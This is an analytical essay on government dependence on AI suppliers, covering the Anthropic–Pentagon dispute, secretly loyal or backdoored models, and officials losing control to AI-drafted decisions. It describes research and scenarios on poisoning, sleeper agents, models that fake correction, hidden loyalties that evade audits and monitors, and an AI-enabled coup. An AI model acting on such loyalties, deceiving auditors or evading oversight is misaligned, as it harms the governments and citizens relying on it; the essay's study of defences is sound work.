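According to that evidence, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The model doesn't change on its own, and the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

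Anthropic still decides what the next version is like and whether to supply it. The Pentagon can keep an old model running, but it misses later improvements, which matters if an adversary is using something newer. Testing protects the Pentagon from faults that testers think to look for, but a developer that wanted hidden control would try to evade the tests.

An agency that uses an ordinary commercial service is more exposed, because the developer can change or withdraw the service for everyone at once. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them, as the journalist Mathew Ingram noted. The US government had forced it to. An agency that had already moved its casework to either model would have had to move it back that day.

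### Terms of use and built-in refusals

A supplier can use its contract to limit what a government does with the AI. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon could have broken these terms without Anthropic knowing, since the company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. Anthropic also had no technical means of stopping a breach, and could only complain, sue or decline to renew the contract. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse to sign them and buy from someone else.

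Such terms give a company more power if officials have to ask it for exceptions. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go past one of the two limits. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, an officer in an emergency could have had to wait for a company executive's permission.

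Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This is a stronger limit than a contract, because the model refuses even when nobody at the company knows about the request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic makes a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security work. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, quotes the company's statement that these models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. A government can test a model for refusals before buying it and ask for a version with fewer of them. But unless the government can retrain the model itself, it needs the developer to make that version.

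When AI replaces government officials, a model built to refuse unlawful orders could restore part of the protection those officials provided by objecting. The company then decides which orders the model should treat as unlawful.

### What the supplier learns

A company that can see how an agency uses its AI learns which tasks go wrong and which offices could no longer do their work without the AI. This knowledge helps the company set the renewal price and design products that rivals can't match. If the customer is an intelligence service, the questions its staff ask could reveal what the service is planning.

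Governments can limit this power by running the model on systems the supplier can't see. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores or the prompts.

The company can still learn from people how the government uses its AI. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The Pentagon's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials cited the executive's remark as a reason to distrust the company.

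### More capable systems kept for internal use

A developer usually finishes a new model before its customers can use it. Forethought warns of *exclusive access*, in which a few company executives or officials alone can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a political strategy with better advice than any opponent could get.

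This might happen partly because rising costs could leave very few developers. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company might also pull far ahead of the others, and its chief executive could restrict the newest system to a small group, citing security or productivity. Like Forethought's other scenarios, this is a forecast. A smaller version of the problem could arise much sooner if an agency had to negotiate a contract using last year's model while its supplier used one that nobody else had.

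Governments could require developers to disclose what their systems can do and to share those systems with several independent bodies. But governments could also demand exclusive access, and Forethought worries about company executives and also about heads of state who demand it.

Anthropic's Mythos model shows how much a government may want a capability that few others have. On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon formally declared the company a risk, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials. By mid-April Amodei was discussing the model with the White House, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic offered Mythos to the government rather than withholding it to win concessions. Even so, officials were seeking the company's help while government lawyers defended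 the ban in court.

### When the developer is foreign

A government that depends on a foreign developer also gives leverage to the developer's home state. In June, for example, the US government used export-control powers to force Anthropic to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. The article calls the move rushed and legally dubious because it also stopped Americans from using an American model at home.

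Americans could take such a complaint to their own courts and to Congress. A foreign ministry that had built a service on one of these models would have had much less recourse. The company's home state could also threaten to cut off access during a trade dispute, or delay its allies' access to the best models. It could do so without the company's agreement, and the company might lose money as a result.

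Poland accepted this kind of risk on 27 November 2026, when it signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven Smart System, battlefield software from the US company Palantir. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this settles where the data is, but not who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year.

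Hosting the system in Poland protects against a sudden shutdown if the software can run without contact with Palantir, but not against a halt in updates. The minister defended the choice by saying that no European company could match Maven and that NATO already uses it in exercises. Poland bought 44% of its imported arms from the United States between 2021 and 2025, so Maven adds to an existing dependence. France, by contrast, said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

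### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited the two uses throughout.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law wasn't written to handle.

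According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement. Based on these statements, the two sides disagreed mainly about who would decide what the military could do.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it didn't accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was therefore treating Anthropic as both indispensable and a danger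 to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump announced the government-wide ban, and Hegseth told every military contractor to stop doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

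| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
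| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work stands, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memo. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She found that its remaining claim, that it couldn't trust Anthropic, rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She held that the Pentagon had violated the company's rights to free speech and fair procedure, but stressed that it could still choose another supplier.

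Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that a developer who trains a model to refuse tasks is deliberately changing how it functions, and that this is manipulation even if the developer does it openly and with "noble intentions". On this reasoning, the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to do work the Pentagon considered necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as also requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

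Both courts could be right about what the two laws mean, because Congress worded them differently. Their accounts of why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile, since they describe the same officials in the same week. Michael's email suggests that he still thought a deal was possible after the punishment was announced, which supports Lin's view that the punishment was for something other than the contract. But the quarrel over the contract began months before either side spoke about it in public, which supports Katsas's view. The Pentagon may have had both motives.

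The majority's definition of manipulation could cover many suppliers. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary could choose which developers to exclude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the reasoning would also apply to a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

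On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360.

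Courts rarely grant full-court rehearings. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects one in Anthropic's case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and no decision on the petition had appeared by early December 2026.

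### A veto or a safeguard?

The Pentagon has a serious point about reliability. A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that sells the military a tool it can't do without and then keeps control over its lawful uses. His statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, comes from a think tank that supports the administration's position.

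Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, which also raises the question of who has the right to decide. Amodei conceded in February that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies.

A contract that permits "all lawful uses" lets the executive branch decide much of what is allowed, because that branch writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful. For example, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract the day after Hegseth's designation and claimed limits much like Anthropic's. But according to Lawfare, the published wording restricts autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite the policy.

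Michael has also described Anthropic's terms as more restrictive than the court records suggest. He said on CNBC on 20 November that they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but RedState, a conservative site, lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had permitted. If the company prohibited only two things, and the Pentagon intended to do neither, the terms had little practical effect on the military.

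Seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties filed a brief for Anthropic on 20 October. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards. MeriTalk quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

A customer that can't accept a supplier's terms usually stops buying from it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The designation went further. Part of it still makes sense as a way to stop relying on Claude, since a military that doesn't trust Claude won't want it in a contractor's targeting software. But that doesn't explain Hegseth's order that contractors stop *all* business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

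### Who had more power?

The government could do the company much more harm than the contract was worth. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. If "several billion" means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic gave this estimate while trying to persuade a judge, but it is clear enough how the government could cause such harm. It could reach Anthropic's private customers through the contractors, and more than a hundred businesses contacted the company with worries about the designation.

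The government still didn't get what it had demanded. Anthropic kept its two limits, and a court struck down the order to contractors. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to hand over what it had refused to sell. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, and its shares closed that day 17% above the offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company, or one that sold mostly to the military, might have given in by March.

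Anthropic could withhold its own model but could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's. xAI, the developer of Grok, quickly agreed to supply its model with no restrictions.

Having several suppliers weakens both a company's leverage and any limit it puts on the government. Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use, independently of the others. With one supplier, the refusal holds 80% of the time. With four, the government needs only one to agree, and the chance that all four refuse is 0.8^4, or about 41%. This differs from a chain of officials, where one refusal can stop an order.

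Punishing one supplier could also make the others less likely to refuse. If each supplier's chance of refusing fell from 80% to 50%, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. That may be why employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting a competitor.

Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI from several independent providers, so that no single company or compromised model controls a vital system. This is good protection against a company that wants power, but much less so against a president who does, because he can give the work to whichever supplier objects least. Forethought therefore also recommends rules on what government AI may do, regardless of who built it.

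A government can have contracts with several AI suppliers and still be unable to replace one quickly. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, yet the Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude. A supplier that fell out with the government in the first week of a war would have considerable leverage until the replacement was ready.

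## Could AI in government be secretly loyal to someone?

Because Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it would not allow, the Pentagon could argue, threaten or buy elsewhere. A developer could instead build its own preferences into a model secretly. Officials would then not know there was anything to object to, and they would keep trusting a system that served the developer's interests.

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) also requires that someone put it there on purpose. Researchers use *principal* to mean the person or organisation that benefits.

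Suppose several ministries use one model to assess bids for contracts, and the model is loyal to a businessman who owns some of the bidders. It favours his companies only when a rival's bid has a real weakness, which it slightly exaggerates, and it scores fairly when an auditor seems likely to check, so an official could defend every assessment it writes.

### Backdoors and accidents

A crude *backdoor* is a fixed trigger that produces a fixed response. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives the example of a model that writes vulnerable code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2026. The attacker chooses the trigger and the response during training, so the model can't adapt to a situation the attacker didn't foresee. The model that assesses bids has no trigger and decides for itself what would help whoever it is loyal to. Many cases fall between these two.

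A backdoor can do great damage without any planning by the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2028 in which Chinese operatives tamper with the training data of a popular coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only into American software. The developer finds out nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which new American code is safe.

A misaligned system may also hide its aims, but nobody chose them. An investigator who suspects a secret loyalty can ask who would benefit and who had access, but those questions don't help much when the misalignment is accidental.

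A secret loyalty can be hard to distinguish from an unintended bias from the outside. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. His company, xAI, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, it wasn't a secret loyalty, though users would have received the same answers either way.

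### From one executive to an army

Forethought describes how AI that is secretly loyal to one chief executive could end up in government. In its scenario, the executive has replaced his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and he tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps build its successors and gives them the same loyalty. Eventually a government uses one of these models in its ministries or weapons.

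In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, Nathan Reeves runs a centralised US government AI project in the 2030s and fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. He has his AI workforce make every new system secretly loyal to him, and outside testers don't detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

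For this to work, AI must be able to do the research without people, nobody who would object can be reading the executive's requests, and the AI must accept an instruction to deceive the company's own customers. Forethought thinks a company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to refuse only illegal instructions, after managers argue that stricter limits would slow the work.

The attacker also has to instill the exact loyalty he intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a model to behave normally on 99% of questions and to lean towards North Korea's view on the rest. Training might instead teach the model to support authoritarian governments in general, which people would notice. Researchers accidentally produced a similar effect when they trained models on examples of insecure code, and the models went on to endorse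 violence and say that AI should enslave humans.

Once planted, the loyalty has to survive further training. If someone plants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the three months of ordinary training that follow could erase it. The attacker would need a model that resists correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed. Planting the loyalty at the very end only delays the problem, because developers keep updating their models after release.

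Forethought expects that passing a secret loyalty on to later AI models would be much easier than planting it in the first one. Other models might detect and oppose the first attempt, whereas later on, AI systems doing the research would help pass on a loyalty they already share. People could still catch them by closely overseeing their work.

A secret loyalty would also have to get through testing before deployment. Auditors might miss it if they have weaker AI than the company, or if the company won't let them see the training data and the model's internals. Government testers could also be examining the wrong product. Forethought points out that defence contractors may use the leading company's AI to design their own weapons, and that this AI could build hidden flaws into them.

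Finally, the model needs to be in a position to act on its loyalty. A military system wouldn't need to control the whole army, since 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey in 1967.

An attacker can recover more easily if ordinary training erases the loyalty than if someone finds it. In the first case, nobody may ever know that it existed, and he can try again with the next model.

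### Who might do it

Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely culprit. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. These leaders are also likely to be among the last people AI replaces at the company.

Even so, Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only moderately likely. Their ranking covers a wider range of attacks, including plain sabotage and crude backdoors, and some of these require no access to the company. For example, an outsider can put poisoned text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. Creating a secretly loyal AI that makes its own plans probably requires more control over training, which gives executives an advantage. Foreign states could get some of the same access by recruiting staff and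 hacking the company.

A government official could plant a secret loyalty if the state had taken over enough of AI development for him to act as a manager, as Reeves does. Ordinary engineers handle the training data directly and attract less attention than their bosses, but one engineer may find the work too hard without a lot of help from AI. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists a misaligned AI system as a possible attacker.

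The protection an agency needs depends on where the threat comes from. The supplier's own security team may stop a foreign spy, but it is much less useful against the chief executive who employs it.

### One model and one spy

A human spy has one job and one clearance, so his employers must recruit someone else to reach another office. Copies of one compromised model could read files at the tax agency, draft orders at the defence ministry and screen job applicants for both at the same time, and the person they secretly serve wouldn't have to recruit anyone inside the government. The model could also give that person's opponents slightly worse advice than it gave him. If it helped train later models, it could pass its loyalty on to them.

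The copies also make the model easier to study. Testers can put one copy through thousands of staged situations, which no employee would tolerate. Developers can read much of the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* compares this to watching a sleeper agent's thoughts through a brain scanner. An agency can also prevent the model from taking notes or sending messages privately. According to the essay, though, all of these checks get harder as models get smarter.

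Using a secretly loyal model at scale also creates more chances for it to reveal its loyalty. If it handles 10 million tasks a day and reveals its loyalty in one out of every million, that happens ten times a day, though somebody still has to recognise one of these mistakes. A single proven case would then discredit every copy of the model, but the agency would have to keep working until it had a replacement.

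### What experimenters have built and found

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it, according to a summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Later researchers found that a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity could detect such backdoors, but nobody has settled whether the test would work on a model trained to defeat it.

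Marks and colleagues (2025) tested detection by having one side train a model with a hidden objective while the other tried to find it with varying amounts of access to the model. Tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable parts could reveal the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the results of direct questioning as mixed.

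Another 2025 study, by Souly and colleagues, measured how many malicious documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne report that 250 were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The largest model needed about as many documents as the smallest, despite being more than twenty times the size. As training sets grow, the malicious documents therefore become a smaller share of the data and are harder to find by sampling.

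An individual may already have planted a backdoor in a commercial model. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator says he placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. This claim rests on an account he co-wrote. If the account is accurate, the backdoor was still crude, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether anyone could plant a sophisticated loyalty through public data.

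Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available model, the largest with 32 billion parameters. If a user showed extreme views that would help a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger and at most 1% of those about a different politician. A less carefully trained version favoured other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, though the researchers think the true figure is closer to 13. The worry that a loyalty could spread to the wrong people therefore has some basis, but more careful training largely prevented the spread.

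They then tested *black-box* audits, in which the auditor can send prompts and read answers but can't look inside the model.

| What the auditors knew | What the audits found |
| --- | --- |
| That a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty | Nothing, with any of five standard techniques |
| The same, plus the kind of situation that sets the loyalty off | Nothing |
| That secret loyalties exist, plus the politician's name | At best 17% of attempts succeeded, and nearly half of the combinations of model and technique still found nothing |
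| Everything | An automated auditor saw the behaviour in 40–50% of audits of the three main models, but also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits of the smallest *untrained* model |

The last row shows the risk of false accusations. An ordinary model can give loyal-looking answers when a tester pushes it towards them, so auditors have to compare each suspect model with a clean one. The samples were small (30 answers for each technique and 20 automated audits for each model at each level of knowledge), and real auditors might be able to look inside the model.

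Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each of several training sets. In the set with one poisoned conversation in eight, the monitor gave its highest warning to seven conversations, five of them poisoned. In the set with about one in 32, it gave that warning to three, one of them poisoned. They conclude that such monitoring is a primary line of defence. But the first sample should have contained about twelve poisoned conversations, so the highest warning probably missed more than half of them. Still, a few genuine examples may be enough for an investigator.

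A more careful attacker might leave no detectable trace. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), an AI judge given exact details of the attack and the corrupted behaviour still failed to filter out the poisoned data. Work from 2025 on "subliminal learning" found that language models can pass behavioural traits to one another through training data that looks harmless. This is the closest evidence for Forethought's chain, since it shows that one model can influence the next in a way that a person reading the data wouldn't notice. However, no model in these experiments tried to make its successors loyal to anyone.

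*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator's success varied widely between models, and it struggled most with those trained hardest not to confess. A real attacker would presumably train a model the same way.

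All of this falls far short of a system that plans over years across several agencies. The Qwen models gave one kind of response to one kind of conversation and didn't look for opportunities to act. Even this narrow loyalty took about 60,000 training examples, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a crude backdoor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce a model that chooses when and how to act.

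In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the intelligence, awareness of their situation and independence to scheme for an attacker, but might gain them in the near future. By November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) had cited an assessment that AI agents inside developers plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small unauthorised operations. That assessment concerned misaligned AI, but an AI with a planned loyalty would need many of the same abilities.

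### Many people, leaks and rivals

A good reason to doubt Forethought's chain is that many people collect a model's data, write its code and run its tests, and any of them might notice something odd. In April 2025 Forethought itself thought it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing.

AI is now taking over much of that work. As of November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and approve the most important decisions. AI companies expect their systems to be able to develop successors without people in 2027 or 2028.

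People also read very little of what the AI does. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 of some 50 to 100 million records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of those flagged. Suppose a secretly loyal model revealed its loyalty in one record out of every million, and the monitors flagged every case. If reviewers picked flagged records at random, they would read a revealing one about once every five to nine months. In practice, AI filters choose which records reviewers see, so they would probably see a blatant case sooner but might never see a subtle one.

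The risk of leaks is another obstacle to building a secretly loyal AI. An executive who needed fifty engineers would have to trust all of them, whereas AI systems doing the same research won't leak the plan unless someone has built them to report such things. But he would still have to tell those systems what he wants in ordinary language. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* therefore suggests monitoring the instructions people give them, which are easier to understand than the systems' own work. This could catch an engineer or a foreign recruit. The same essay says that senior executives can bypass monitoring. They are the culprits Forethought fears most, and this measure would protect least against them unless the records also went to someone they couldn't dismiss.

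Comparing models from rival companies could help expose a secret loyalty, because the models are unlikely to share the same one. The essay suggests giving the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and looking for the one that disagrees. The Pentagon could already try this with the models on GenAI.mil. It would work well for a calculation with one right answer. But models with no secret loyalty often disagree about which of two bids is better, so a loyal model's biased choice could go unnoticed.

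Cross-checking fails if one attacker compromises every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no rival can judge its work. The essay predicts that the second is more likely than not once AI does the research, though a government would have some warning if its other suppliers began to fall behind.

A short list of suspects would also help auditors. The essay counts about 25 high-priority principals, mostly leaders of governments and AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training raises the count to between 500 and 2,000. Lamerton and Roger are less hopeful, because an auditor also has to guess what triggers the loyalty. With 100 possible triggers and 20 audits of each principal-trigger pair, 25 principals would require 50,000 audits and 2,000 principals would require 4 million.

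Better AI could make even millions of audits affordable, so this defence might grow stronger as AI takes over research. But it depends on auditing systems that the attacker hasn't tampered with. In a 2026 experiment, Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor in an AI safety filter with just 32 poisoned examples, and the filter's performance dropped so little that testers could miss the change. An agency could get its model and its monitor from different developers, provided the monitor was good enough to check the model.

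## How could officials lose control of decisions without anyone taking it from them?

Someone has to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, but officials could also lose control of decisions when nobody is plotting and every system does roughly what its buyers wanted. They would keep their jobs and go on signing decisions, but AI systems would determine most of what they signed. Something similar might happen to a whole country if its government came to need its citizens less and gradually stopped serving them.

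### Who prepares the decision

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that whoever filters the reports, supplies the background and drafts the default decision can govern in practice, even when someone else has the final say. The title refers to the ministers who served China's emperors.

In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. No single ruler could answer every report and petition from the provinces, so secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each one on a slip of paper. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink. He could do so with a stroke of the brush, but if he rejected it he had to work out and write another answer himself. The dynasty's official history records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

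Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried military messages came to decide which messages the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a campaign, it came too late to affect his decision.

An AI system can do all of this work at once. Suppose the file for the veteran's disability claim runs to 400 pages. The claims officer has 40 claims to finish in an eight-hour day, which gives her 12 minutes for this one.

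1. **Sorting.** The system compares the claim with past ones and marks it as routine, because it resembles thousands of earlier refusals. It therefore goes to the officer's queue and not to a specialist.
2. **Background.** The system searches the file for passages that bear on the claim and keeps the ten closest matches. A field medic's note ties the injury to military service, but the medic wrote it in slang, and it ranks fourteenth. The officer reads a summary that is accurate about everything it includes.
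3. **Drafting.** The system writes a two-page refusal that cites the right regulation. The officer can accept it in a minute. To reject it, she would have to search 400 pages for evidence she doesn't know exists and then write her own decision.
4. **Signing.** If she overrules the system and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is hers alone. If she signs and the system is wrong, she can say that it is usually reliable. She signs.
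5. **Measuring.** Her manager sees how many claims she closed and how many people appealed. The veteran doesn't know that the note went missing, so he doesn't appeal, and the office counts the refusal as a success.

The officer could have granted the claim at any point, but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to.

It is hard to say who refused this veteran. A Ming secretary had a career and allies to look after, but a ranking formula has no interests. The people who cut the list at ten passages may not have been thinking of claims like this one. Power that an official loses this way doesn't have to pass to anyone, though a political leader or supplier who learned to adjust the ranking could later gain it.

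Niu also looked for signs of this in statistics for ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. After a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. A 0.1 rise in the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure the next year.

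This evidence is weak. The main estimate is based on 80 observations and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second version is significant but uses data from only six countries. The database also depends on press reports. Niu accepts that the figures can't show whether digital agencies hide their failures or have fewer of them.

### How much a reviewer can catch

Agencies that can't reread every file often check a sample. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day and get 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions at random will see about 2 of the 200 errors. On about 13% of days (0.98^100), she will see none. Checking all 10,000 decisions at five minutes each would take 833 hours, a full day's work for 104 people.

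Random checks are better for measuring a system's errors than for correcting them. After 20 working days, the reviewer has read 2,000 decisions containing about 40 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate, and perhaps to notice that most errors concern people with irregular work, whose cases she can then check more often. But she has to recognise the errors. If she reads only the summary and the draft, the veteran's refusal will look correct to her too.

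Experiments show that people often miss such errors, though how often depends heavily on the task. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules. Some worked alone, and others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

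On the questions used to test wrong suggestions, caseworkers working alone got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was 0.04, close to zero.

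The chatbots still helped on average. Without them, caseworkers were right 49% of the time. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised that by 8 percentage points, and the best raised it by 27. A manager could therefore reasonably introduce such a tool, even though her staff would then miss some errors they used to catch.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice.

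The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap. However, the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds against 52% for the public, and people who know the answer have less reason to change it. The design probably also made everyone more independent than an official would be, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the claims officer sees the draft first.

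People may defer to human experts as readily as to algorithms. In Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found no significant difference in how readily participants followed advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. But deference to an algorithm can affect more decisions, because a human expert can't advise on 10,000 cases a day.

Better AI won't necessarily make reviewers more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people accept more wrong advice from a system that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for weeks has good reason to spend less effort looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this tendency varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, so an agency can influence it.

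### An official calls human review "untenable"

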